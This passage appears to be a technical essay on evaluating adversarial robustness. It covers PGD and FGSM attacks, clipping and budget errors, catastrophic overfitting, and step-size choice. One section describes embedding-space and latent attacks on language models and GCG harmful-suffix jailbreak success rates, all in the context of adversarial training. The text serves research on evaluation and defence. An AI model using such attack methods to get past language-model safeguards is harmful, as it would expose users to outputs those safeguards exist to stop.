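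A misprint can lead to the same error. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed to detect adversarial examples by comparing a model's predictions before and after simplifying the picture. Their formula for the basic iterative method is

$$x'_{m+1}=x'_m+\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(g(x'_m),y))\big)$$

where g is the model and J is the loss. The clip encloses the step alone, when it should enclose the whole updated picture. Taken literally, the formula makes no sense. If a pixel is 0.5, ε is 0.03 and the step is 0.01, clipping the step to within ε of the pixel turns 0.01 into 0.47, and the pixel jumps to 0.97. A programmer who tried to make sense of it might clip the step to between −ε and ε, which leaves the total unlimited. The sentence beside the formula describes the correct operation, so the misprint probably says nothing about how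 Xu and colleagues ran their experiments.

Setting the budget in normalised units is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look more robust than it is. Many image classifiers subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for common collections of photographs. An attack that applies ε = 8/255 to the normalised values can change each colour value in the original picture by only 0.25 × 8, or about two levels. Normalising also changes the valid range. With an average of 0.48, black becomes −1.92 and full brightness becomes 2.08, so clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 would raise every darker-than-average pixel to the average and ruin the picture.

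The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixels and backpropagation handles the scaling. Durgule avoided the problem by not normalising, and stated that pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that budgets were 0.1 and 0.2, and that gradients were with respect to the raw pixels. Readers need these details to interpret the budgets, and can't get them from library defaults. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*, for instance, sets the valid range to 0 and 1 unless the user changes it, which is right only for unnormalised inputs. The library's own implementation also treats the perturbation ball and the valid range as separate constraints. For l1 and l2 budgets, applying them in sequence generally isn't an exact projection.

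Image files store pixel values as whole levels, but attacks compute with fractions, so saving an adversarial example rounds it. Kurakin and colleagues avoid fractions by taking steps of one level. After a random start, values that haven't reached the edge of the box are usually fractional, and rounding moves each by up to half a level. That is 6% of an eight-level budget but half of a one-level budget. For an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the rounding errors typically have an l2 norm of about 0.063, an eighth of the budget. Some adversarial examples will stop working once saved, so an attacker who has to submit a file can't use them.

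Rounding can also push an image over the budget. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a value of 120 can rise to 127.65, which rounds to 128, a change of 8 levels. With a budget of 8 levels, code that drops the fraction instead of rounding can turn 111.9999 into 111, which is 9 levels below 120.

Evaluators can catch most of these errors by reloading each saved image, comparing it with the original in whole pixel levels, and running the model on it again. If the largest change is 20 levels under a budget of 8, the clip is in the wrong place. If the largest change across a whole test set is only 2 levels, this suggests that the budget was applied in normalised units, since a working l∞ attack pushes many pixel values to the limit of the budget.

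### What clipping at every step discards

Even correct clipping discards information about how strongly the gradient was pushing a colour value outwards once that value reaches the edge of the box. With sign steps, clipping removes at most α from the change to each colour value per step, but a raw-gradient attack can lose much more because its steps vary in size. Clipping also turns very large steps into jumps between corners of the box, and it can trap the attack in a cycle.

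Suppose the budget is eight levels and successive raw-gradient steps would change one colour value by +6, +6, +6, −4 and −4. With clipping at every step, the total change is 6, 8, 8, 4 and 0, so the value ends where it began even though the upward steps add up to more than the downward ones. Without clipping, the total would be 6, 12, 18, 14 and 10, and a copy of that total clipped to the budget would stay at 8 from the second step on.

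Yang and colleagues call their attack with an unclipped running total raw gradient descent (RGD). With h as this hidden total, each step is

$$h^{t+1}=h^t+\alpha\,\nabla_x L\big(x+\Pi(h^t),\,y\big)$$

Here Π clips the perturbation, and the attack also clips its final output. The only extra requirement is storing the hidden total, h. The drawback is that the picture responds late when the gradient really has reversed. For example, a value with a hidden total of 18 needs three steps of −4 to change the picture.

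Yang and colleagues compared the attacks at seven steps in 19 combinations of model and budget, tuning the step size for each. RGD gave a lower robust accuracy than sign-based PGD in 17 cases and tied in two. The median difference was about 0.3 percentage points and the largest was 1.15. The gap between RGD and the raw-gradient attack that clips at every step was sometimes far larger. On one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was 19.1% under raw gradients with clipping at every step, 14.2% under sign-based PGD and 13.4% under RGD. Clipping at every step therefore explains much of why raw gradients had seemed weak.

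They also give a theorem, for a network with one hidden layer, that bounds the rise in loss from one step in terms of the size of the change in the perturbation. They use it to explain why attacks that change more pixels do better, but an upper bound doesn't show that a larger change produces a larger rise.

The advantage of RGD shrinks as the attack runs longer. In tests with 5, 10 and 20 steps, sign-based PGD had nearly caught up at 20 steps. Yang and colleagues then replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD attack with RGD steps. Robust accuracy was up to three points lower than with the original attack after two steps, but the difference after 100 steps was at most 0.33 points across 11 models. RGD therefore adds little to a 100-step evaluation, though it might help a bit more in one limited to five or ten steps.

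The evidence for RGD still seems to come mainly from these original experiments. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) relays the finding that RGD consistently outperforms PGD. Doldo and colleagues say that, in general, attacks that don't take the sign of the gradient are often comparable to PGD once they run for enough iterations, which fits the shrinking gap.

Another method also keeps some information about gradient size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that taking the sign amounts to dividing each gradient entry by its own size, and proposes dividing by the accumulated size of past gradients instead. If an entry stays constant, its steps shrink in the ratio 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, whereas sign steps never shrink. Croce and Hein's l1 attack spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the allowed radius and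 30% in one of twice the radius, then projects into the true ball for the rest. Unlike RGD, it runs the model on images outside the budget, so only errors from the last phase count.

### Budgets for vision-language and language models

Pixel budgets carry over fairly directly to vision-language models, which take both a picture and text as input. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same l∞ update, with the same projection after each step. An l2 budget needs more care because the change it allows per pixel depends on the number of pixels. A length of 0.5 allows an average change of about 2.3 levels on a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.2 levels on a 336×336 colour picture, where rounding would remove most of it. Vision-language models often resize pictures, so an evaluator also has to say whether the budget applies before or after resizing. A pixel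 budget also doesn't cover the prompt text, which an attacker may be able to change freely.

Text cannot be changed by small amounts in this way. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Attackers who can only type must choose among whole tokens, and that search takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead ran PGD on the embeddings during adversarial training. Each attack took ten forward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 for an earlier method that searched over tokens.

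Xhonneux and colleagues use an l2 ball around each token's embedding as the budget, so a longer prompt gives the attack more room in total. Embeddings have no valid range like the 0 to 1 of pixels, so shrinking any token's change that exceeds ε to length ε is an exact projection. They set ε relative to the average size of the model's token embeddings, at 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the model. They found that a larger ε made models more robust but less useful, so choosing ε means balancing safety against usefulness, whereas an image budget is meant to preserve what a person sees.

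In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used radii of 0.05 to 0.10 times the average embedding length in the current batch of training text. If the average length is 4, a setting of 0.05 gives a radius of 0.2. This scaling makes the setting more comparable between models, but the radius changes slightly from batch to batch. Elimadi also compared the loss under a one-step and a ten-step attack, and accepted a robust model only if the two losses were within 0.10 of each other. This guards against accepting a model that resists only the one-step attack, though both attacks rely on the same gradients.

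Other researchers perturb the hidden activations, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares a version of Llama 2 7B trained against l2 perturbations of its embeddings with one trained against l2 perturbations at its fourth layer. The perturbation radii have no common unit across papers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses ε = 0.05 at a single layer, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses ε = 2.0 at four layers of each of three models.

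The second radius is 40 times the first, but the second attack isn't necessarily stronger, because activations can differ greatly in size between models and between layers. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten often leaves every output unchanged, yet it makes the same ε a tenth as large relative to the activations. The attack with radius 2.0 also may not reach its limit. It takes eight steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so how far it moves depends on the optimiser and the size of the gradients.

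A radius in embedding space is also little guide to which texts the model can withstand. Most points in the ball correspond to no text, and a ball with a radius of 5% or 10% of the typical embedding length will usually contain no other token. Many real attacks add new tokens to the end of the prompt rather than slightly moving the existing embeddings. A model could resist every perturbation in the ball and still fail against such a suffix, or it could fail at points in the ball that no text can reach. Accuracy under an embedding attack is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on accuracy under text attacks.

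Training on these balls does help against text attacks, and Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain why in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove an upper bound on the error of a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, under attacks on the original inputs. The bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. It also depends on the embedding matrix, and it gives no way to convert a radius into a number of tokens an attacker may change.

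In Fu and Wang's experiments, the same radius had different effects on different models. They trained six language models with ε = 0.05 and then attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a harmful suffix. The training reduced GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2-7B. Answer quality also fell by different amounts. Mistral's win rate against a reference model dropped from 91% to 16%, while Llama-2's dropped from 87% to 68%.

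Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggested using the embedding attack as a less compute-intensive proxy for GCG. A correlation that strong across only four models would give the p-value they report, 0.0075, so the proxy needs more testing before it can replace text attacks in an evaluation. Some training methods already combine embedding and text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, MixAT, which adds some token-level attacks to the embedding perturbations and takes about as long to run as methods that use embeddings alone.

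## Why the multi-step attack became the standard test

Evaluators probably abandoned FGSM, which needs only one gradient per picture, because it ranked models incorrectly. A model can learn to resist FGSM while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples and found that, at large budgets, the networks had no robustness to PGD. FGSM uses the true label to compute a single perturbation for each picture, so a network can learn to recognise these perturbations without becoming harder to fool with others. At smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train on.

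### The collapse of single-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) studied this failure in *Fast is better than free* because they wanted to train with FGSM, which saves a lot of time. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways with a budget of 8/255 and tested each version with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
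|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Plain FGSM training produced a model with good clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The model became somewhat robust at first, but its accuracy under PGD then dropped to zero within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They kept part of the robustness by running PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopping when accuracy on that batch fell.

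Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a run epoch by epoch. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. An evaluator relying on FGSM would therefore have been nearly right for 22 epochs, then would have reported that robustness had doubled when the model had lost all of it.

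To find out what had changed, they measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original picture and the gradient at a random point x + η in the ball:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere. During the collapse, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the angle between gradients grew from about 18 degrees to about 87.

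The same collapse happened even in a small network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each of which compares one small pattern with every patch of the picture. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

There are two explanations of why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that the training examples then cover the whole ball and not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD while forcing every perturbation into a corner, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, which reduces the error of the linear approximation. For a step size up to 2ε and n colour values, the root-mean-square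 length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is 89% of the length of a plain FGSM perturbation. With α = 16/255 it is 100%, which fits the collapse in the table. FGSM with no random start and its step cut to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start and α = 10/255 (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping), so the second explanation looks approximately right.

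A random start mostly postpones the problem. It raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse when they trained on ImageNet with FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255, but they did see one with two-step PGD at larger budgets on CIFAR-10. An FGSM-trained model may or may not be robust, and its accuracy under FGSM doesn't show which. Wong and colleagues concluded that a rough attack can be enough for training, but that testing requires many steps and several restarts.

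### One problem for training and testing

Mądry and colleagues combined training and attacking in a single formula, known as the min-max formulation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and the expectation is an average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is training, where the goal is to find weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation of each picture. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

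The formula sets a goal that doesn't depend on any particular attack, because if the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation in the ball fools the model. The formula also explains why PGD is used in both training and testing. In adversarial training, PGD perturbs each batch of images, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. In testing, PGD perturbs the images but the weights stay unchanged.

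The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, so it isn't obvious that this training step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth losses, the gradient of the worst-case loss can be computed with the perturbation held fixed at its worst value. For example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the weight and δ is the perturbation, and the budget is large. The worst δ is θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its slope is θ. Holding δ fixed and differentiating the original loss with respect to θ gives δ, which is also θ. Networks with ReLU units don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

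The main drawback is that training with N steps of PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues needed about 83 hours on their hardware to run the original seven-step recipe for CIFAR-10.

Using the same attack for training and testing is also risky, because a model may overfit to the attack it trained on, as FGSM-trained models do. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it is believed to be the strongest available.

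### The 100,000 random starts

All of this depends on PGD getting close to the true inner maximum, but each run climbs only one peak of the loss. To see how much the choice of peak matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. They continued every run until the loss stopped rising, and tested both normally and adversarially trained networks.

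The runs evidently found many different peaks of nearly the same height. For each picture and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The peaks were far apart, with l2 distances close to the average distance between two random points in the ball, which is about 1.42 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget (opposite corners are 3.48 apart). The angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

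From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher peaks than PGD does. PGD would then be a "universal" first-order attack, and a model that withstands it would withstand all other first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with realistic computing power. They acknowledged that their experiment doesn't rule out much higher isolated peaks, and argued only that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

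Other attacks on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model gave some further support. The model's accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, 46.8% under 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss function, and at least 64% under perturbations computed on other networks.

### How far the conjecture holds

The experiment used a hundred thousand starts per picture, but it covered only ten pictures and two kinds of training. A different training method can make the loss so uneven that most PGD runs get stuck on low peaks. This later happened with logit pairing, which trains a model to give similar logits to pairs of pictures.

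Random starts are also a poor way to find rare peaks. If a fraction p of starting points leads to a higher peak, the chance that all 100,000 runs miss it is $(1-p)^{100000}$, which is 5% for p = 0.00003. The experiment therefore gives little information about peaks reached from fewer than about three in 100,000 starting points, and a peak in a 3,072-dimensional box could easily be much harder to reach than that. An attacker might still reach such a peak by starting from a better point, such as a perturbation that already fools a similar model.

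PGD's record on adversarially trained models is the best evidence against these objections. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method on two small MNIST networks with a budget of 0.1. The PGD-trained network had 97.7% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% verified accuracy. For the network trained on single-step attacks from random starts, the figures were 97.5% and 96.8%. PGD therefore missed errors on at most about 1% of images.

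Exact verification is infeasible for larger networks, so PGD has to be compared with stronger attacks instead. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD with a fixed step size and up to 1,000 steps on twelve models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their figures were within one percentage point of AutoAttack's on all but one of the five ImageNet models, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. These results are good support for using PGD on models of this kind, but much weaker support for using it alone on a new kind of defence, because most leaderboard models were trained on attacked images, which tends to keep the loss smooth enough for PGD to work.

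Seven points is also a meaningful difference. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the gap between PGD and stronger attacks to the cross-entropy loss, which is only a proxy for misclassification. In one of its examples, PGD reduced the true class's probability to 30%, for a loss of 1.20, but no other class had more than about 20%, so the prediction was still correct. Another attack left the true class at 35%, for a lower loss of 1.06, but fooled the model because it raised one wrong class to 57%.

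Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the true class and then concentrates the remaining probability on a single wrong class. They compared it with PGD and with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, allowing each attack 500 steps in total. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, the success rates were 56.6% for PGD, 57.3% for Auto-PGD and 58.8% for SDM. On three models with other forms of adversarial training, SDM beat PGD by about six percentage points, while Auto-PGD beat PGD by less than one.

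On the images where SDM succeeded and PGD failed, SDM's average cross-entropy loss was lower, at 1.03 compared with 1.19 for PGD. The conjecture may well be true as stated, but these results weaken the conclusion people usually draw from it, because an attack can find noticeably more errors without reaching a higher loss. Evaluators can address this by keeping PGD's steps and projection and changing the loss it maximizes.

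### Cost, simplicity and current use

PGD is also convenient. Twenty steps on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about as many forward and backward passes as four epochs of ordinary training. The code is a short loop, and once the threat model fixes the budget, the evaluator chooses only the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Among the alternatives, attacks that use only the predicted class need many more queries, and exact verification took too long even on Wong and colleagues' small MNIST networks when the budget rose to 0.3.

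By 2019 Carlini and colleagues were recommending PGD as the starting point for l∞ evaluations. They advised against ever relying on FGSM alone, noting that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to serve as a strong test. But they did not consider any attack universal, arguing that every attack makes assumptions about the model, so the best attack on one model may do much worse on another.

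PGD also adapts easily to new tasks, because only the loss has to change. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies it to object detectors, which locate things in a picture and have no single true class, so the attack lowers the sum of the detector's confidence scores. The main test uses ten steps of size ε/4, with checks at up to 100 steps and with Auto-PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* uses only untargeted PGD to attack the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision.

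In 2026 Liu and colleagues still described PGD and its variants as almost "the universal benchmark", while proposing a replacement. Doldo and colleagues argue that PGD should be the first attack in any evaluation, because if it quickly makes the model misclassify an image, there is no need to run a slower attack on that image. Durgule measured robust accuracy using PGD with 20 steps and three restarts.

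Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, call PGD with random restarts the standard reference attack for l∞ robustness. Their best MNIST model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2, while the models trained without their penalty essentially collapsed. Because the penalty uses random noise rather than adversarial examples, PGD's good record on adversarially trained models is only limited evidence that it measures this model's robustness accurately. Khan and colleagues also ran FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, and they describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

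Single-step tests are still in use. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test, as one component of a broader security score, although it acknowledges that PGD is substantially stronger. The model that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked past epoch 23 would score very well on an FGSM test.

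## Choosing the step size

PGD can be weaker than FGSM if the evaluator chooses a bad step size. If the steps are too short, the run ends before the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball, and if they are too long, clipping removes most of each step and the search skips the points inside the ball. Most adversarially trained models give almost the same robust accuracy over a fairly wide range of step sizes, but for some other defences, changing only the step size changes robust accuracy by ten percentage points.

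### Maximum travel

In n steps of size α, a colour value can move by at most nα, which is the attack's maximum travel. An attack that starts from the original picture needs

$$n\alpha\ge\varepsilon$$

to bring a value to the edge of the box. A random start can place a value at one edge when the loss is highest at the other, so a run that should be able to reach every point in the box needs nα ≥ 2ε. With less travel than that, only some values can get across. The distance from a uniformly random start to a given edge is itself uniform between 0 and 2ε, so the share of values that can reach that edge is nα/(2ε).

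Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The maximum travel is therefore 0.4, which is enough to get from the original picture to the edge of the box but not to cross its full width of 0.6. By the formula, a third of the values can't reach a given edge. The real shortfall is smaller because most MNIST pixels are black and can only get lighter, by up to 0.3, which a travel of 0.4 covers. White pixels can only get darker, also by up to 0.3, so the shortfall affects only grey pixels with values between 0.1 and 0.9.

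In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the CIFAR-10 attacks used steps of two pixel levels and a budget of eight, so each value could vary within a range 16 levels wide. Training used seven steps, which can move a value at most 14 levels, so one in eight random starting values is too far from a given edge of the range to reach it. The strongest test attack used 20 steps, which can move a value up to 40 levels, enough to cross the range two and a half times. The model's accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under 20. The extra travel may have contributed to the drop, but the longer attack also computed 13 more gradients per image, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

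The calculation also assumes that a value always moves in the same direction. Each step in the wrong direction wastes two steps, because the attack needs another to undo it. A run whose steps add up to exactly ε will therefore reach the edge only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

### Ten steps that were weaker than one

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, encountered the problem of short steps while attacking two small neural networks used in cybersecurity, one that labels network traffic records as normal or malicious and one that detects phishing sites. They normalised the input features, so a budget of 0.30 lets the attacker change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their Robustness Index is the accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured at ten evenly spaced points. A stronger attack gives a lower index.

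Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01 at every budget and was weaker than FGSM on both datasets. After reviewers of an earlier paper questioned this, they repeated the attack with five step sizes. The table gives the index for the network-traffic model, the maximum distance the attack can travel, and the number of non-zero budgets at which it can reach the edge from the original record.

| Attack | Step size | Maximum travel | Budgets with a reachable edge | Robustness Index |
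|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | ε | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |

PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, and in the same interval the steps become long enough for PGD to reach the edge of every budget. Doubling the step size from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the index by only 0.005, which may be noise because each figure comes from a single run. Longer steps also made the attack stronger on the phishing data, where PGD overtook FGSM by a step size of 0.05. PGD's weakness at small step sizes seems to come almost entirely from not moving far enough from the original input.

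Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame clipping, which they think keeps the attack away from the edge of the allowed range at small budgets, and they consider ten steps of 0.01 enough for a budget of 0.30. But ten such steps can move a feature by at most 0.10, so at larger budgets the attack falls short of the edge and clipping has no effect. At the smallest budget, 0.033, four steps in one direction bring a feature to the edge, and clipping then holds it there. If the runs start from the original record, the attack follows the same path at every budget from 0.10 upwards, so the measured accuracy must stay flat over the upper two thirds of the budget range.

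They also describe the effect as specific to tabular data with normalised features. The travel calculation depends only on n, α and ε, not on the kind of data. The MNIST attack by Mądry and colleagues uses the same step size and largest budget, and would have the same problem if it stopped after ten steps. Normalisation may matter indirectly, because it changes the size of a typical budget. A step of 0.01 is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget but only a thirtieth of 0.30, so a step size that works for CIFAR-10 images can be far too small for normalised tabular data.

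They recommend that future work set α to ε/n separately for each budget. Scaling the step with the budget is right, because a fixed step that is long enough for the largest budget can be very long for the smallest. Their step of 0.10, for example, is three times the smallest budget. But ε/n is the shortest step that can take a feature from its original value to the edge of the budget in n steps, and it does so only if every step moves the feature in the same direction. Their best results came from step sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, which are 1.7 and 3.3 times ε/n at the largest budget and larger multiples at the smaller ones.

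### Steps that are too long

Suppose α = 2ε. Before the step, each change δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so a sign step followed by clipping gives

$$g_i>0:\quad \delta_i+2\varepsilon\ \ge\ \varepsilon,\ \text{ which clips to } +\varepsilon$$

$$g_i<0:\quad \delta_i-2\varepsilon\ \le\ -\varepsilon,\ \text{ which clips to } -\varepsilon$$

Every colour value with a non-zero gradient therefore ends up at an edge, wherever it was before. (Near black or full brightness, the edge is the end of the valid range. The allowed interval is then narrower than 2ε, so the argument still holds.) If no gradient entry is zero, the whole update reduces to

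$$\delta^{t+1}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{t},y)\big)$$

When α = 2ε, each clipped step is FGSM with the gradient taken at the current point. The search jumps from one corner of the box to another and never tests a point in the interior. Longer steps give the same result, so there is no reason to try α above 2ε.

Shorter steps let each pixel value take more positions. An attack that starts from the original picture with α = ε can shift a pixel value by −ε, 0 or ε. It can reach nine positions with α = ε/4 and 21 with α = ε/10.

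The two-pixel model from the description of PGD's steps shows the problems with very small and very large step sizes. The budget is three levels, and the model errs when the first pixel's change is above 2.5 and the second's is close to 1.8. The table shows the results of ten steps from the original picture at each of five step sizes.

| Step size | Maximum travel | Result of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
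| 0.2 | 2 | no error found, since the first pixel only reaches 2 |
| 0.3 (ε/10) | 3 | error at step 9 |
| 0.75 (ε/4) | 7.5 | error at step 4 |
| 3 (ε) | 30 | no error found, alternates between (3, 3) and (3, 0) |
| 6 (2ε) | 60 | no error found, alternates between (3, 3) and (3, −3) |

With the two longest steps, the attack first lands on the corner that FGSM tests. The gradient there correctly shows that the second pixel has gone too far, but the next step takes it too far in the other direction. More steps won't help, because the attack has entered a cycle.

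Testing only corners doesn't necessarily weaken an attack much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training on corners alone worked as well as ordinary PGD training, and sign steps leave most colour values at an edge anyway. But their search could still pass through the interior on its way to a corner, whereas a search with steps of 2ε can't, so it can't make small corrections.

### Three step sizes on real defences

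*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 published models that defend against l∞ attacks. Every attack used the cross-entropy loss, 100 iterations and five restarts. Even with the smallest step, an attack could move up to 10ε in total, so any differences must come from how the attack searched rather than how far it could move.

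The table gives robust accuracy in percent for six of the models, alongside the AutoAttack figure. The first three use fairly standard adversarial training. Zhang and Wang trained the feature-scattering model on perturbations chosen for how much they shift the network's internal features instead of how much they raise the loss. Another defence restricts the network's hidden features, and the last model is an ensemble whose members were trained to differ from each other.

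| Model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.04 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.10 | 45.93 | 47.45 | 43.21 |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 31.5 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 36.64 |
| Restricted hidden features, CIFAR-10 | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 0.28 |
| Diverse ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 7.27 | 5.96 | 17.23 | 1.02 |

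On the model by Mądry and colleagues, step sizes of ε/10 and ε/4 give results that differ by 0.1 percentage points, while jumping between corners misses errors on a further 1.6% of the images. One would expect this from a smooth loss, where the gradient changes little between nearby points and small corrections help. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that other settings made no significant difference when they chose their 20-step attack.

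The order reverses on the feature-scattering model, where the longest step, the worst choice on the first three models, gives a robust accuracy almost ten points lower than ε/4 does. Croce and Hein think that such defences probably distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient ascent works badly, and that PGD with a huge step then acts as an "informed random search". If the loss is full of small bumps, an attack with short steps climbs the nearest one and stays there, while an attack with steps of 2ε leaves it at once. When the gradient changes sign erratically from point to point, each jump flips a different set of colour values, so 100 iterations and five restarts can test up to 500 scattered corners per picture.

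Their results with momentum support this explanation. With momentum, the attack moves three quarters of the way towards the clipped point and adds a quarter of its previous move, which makes the jumps less extreme. At a step size of 2ε, this strengthened the attack on the model by Mądry and colleagues, lowering robust accuracy from 46.46% to 44.99%, but weakened it on the feature-scattering model, raising robust accuracy from 57.31% to 61.15%. Less extreme jumps thus helped only where the gradient was informative. An evaluator could test this more directly by trying the same number of randomly chosen corners. If they do about as well as the steps of 2ε, the gradient is contributing very little.

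### What the spread between step sizes shows

The 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 fall into two groups. The highest and lowest of the three PGD figures are less than two points apart for 17 models and more than four points apart for the other eight.

If the spread is large, PGD may greatly overestimate robustness even at the best step size. On five of the eight models with a large spread, the lowest PGD figure was at least 17 points above AutoAttack's. For one of these, the feature-scattering model, tuning the step size lowered measured robust accuracy from 67% to 57%, but AutoAttack's figure was 37%. A large spread doesn't always mean a large overestimate, since on the other three models the best step size came within about four points of AutoAttack.

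A small spread is a better sign than a large one, but it doesn't prove that the PGD figure is accurate. On 14 of the 17 models with a small spread, the best PGD figure was within five points of AutoAttack's. On the other three, it was too high by 8.7, 12.5 and 85.7 points. The 85.7-point gap came from a CIFAR-10 network that had about 85.7% robust accuracy at all three step sizes and 0% under AutoAttack.

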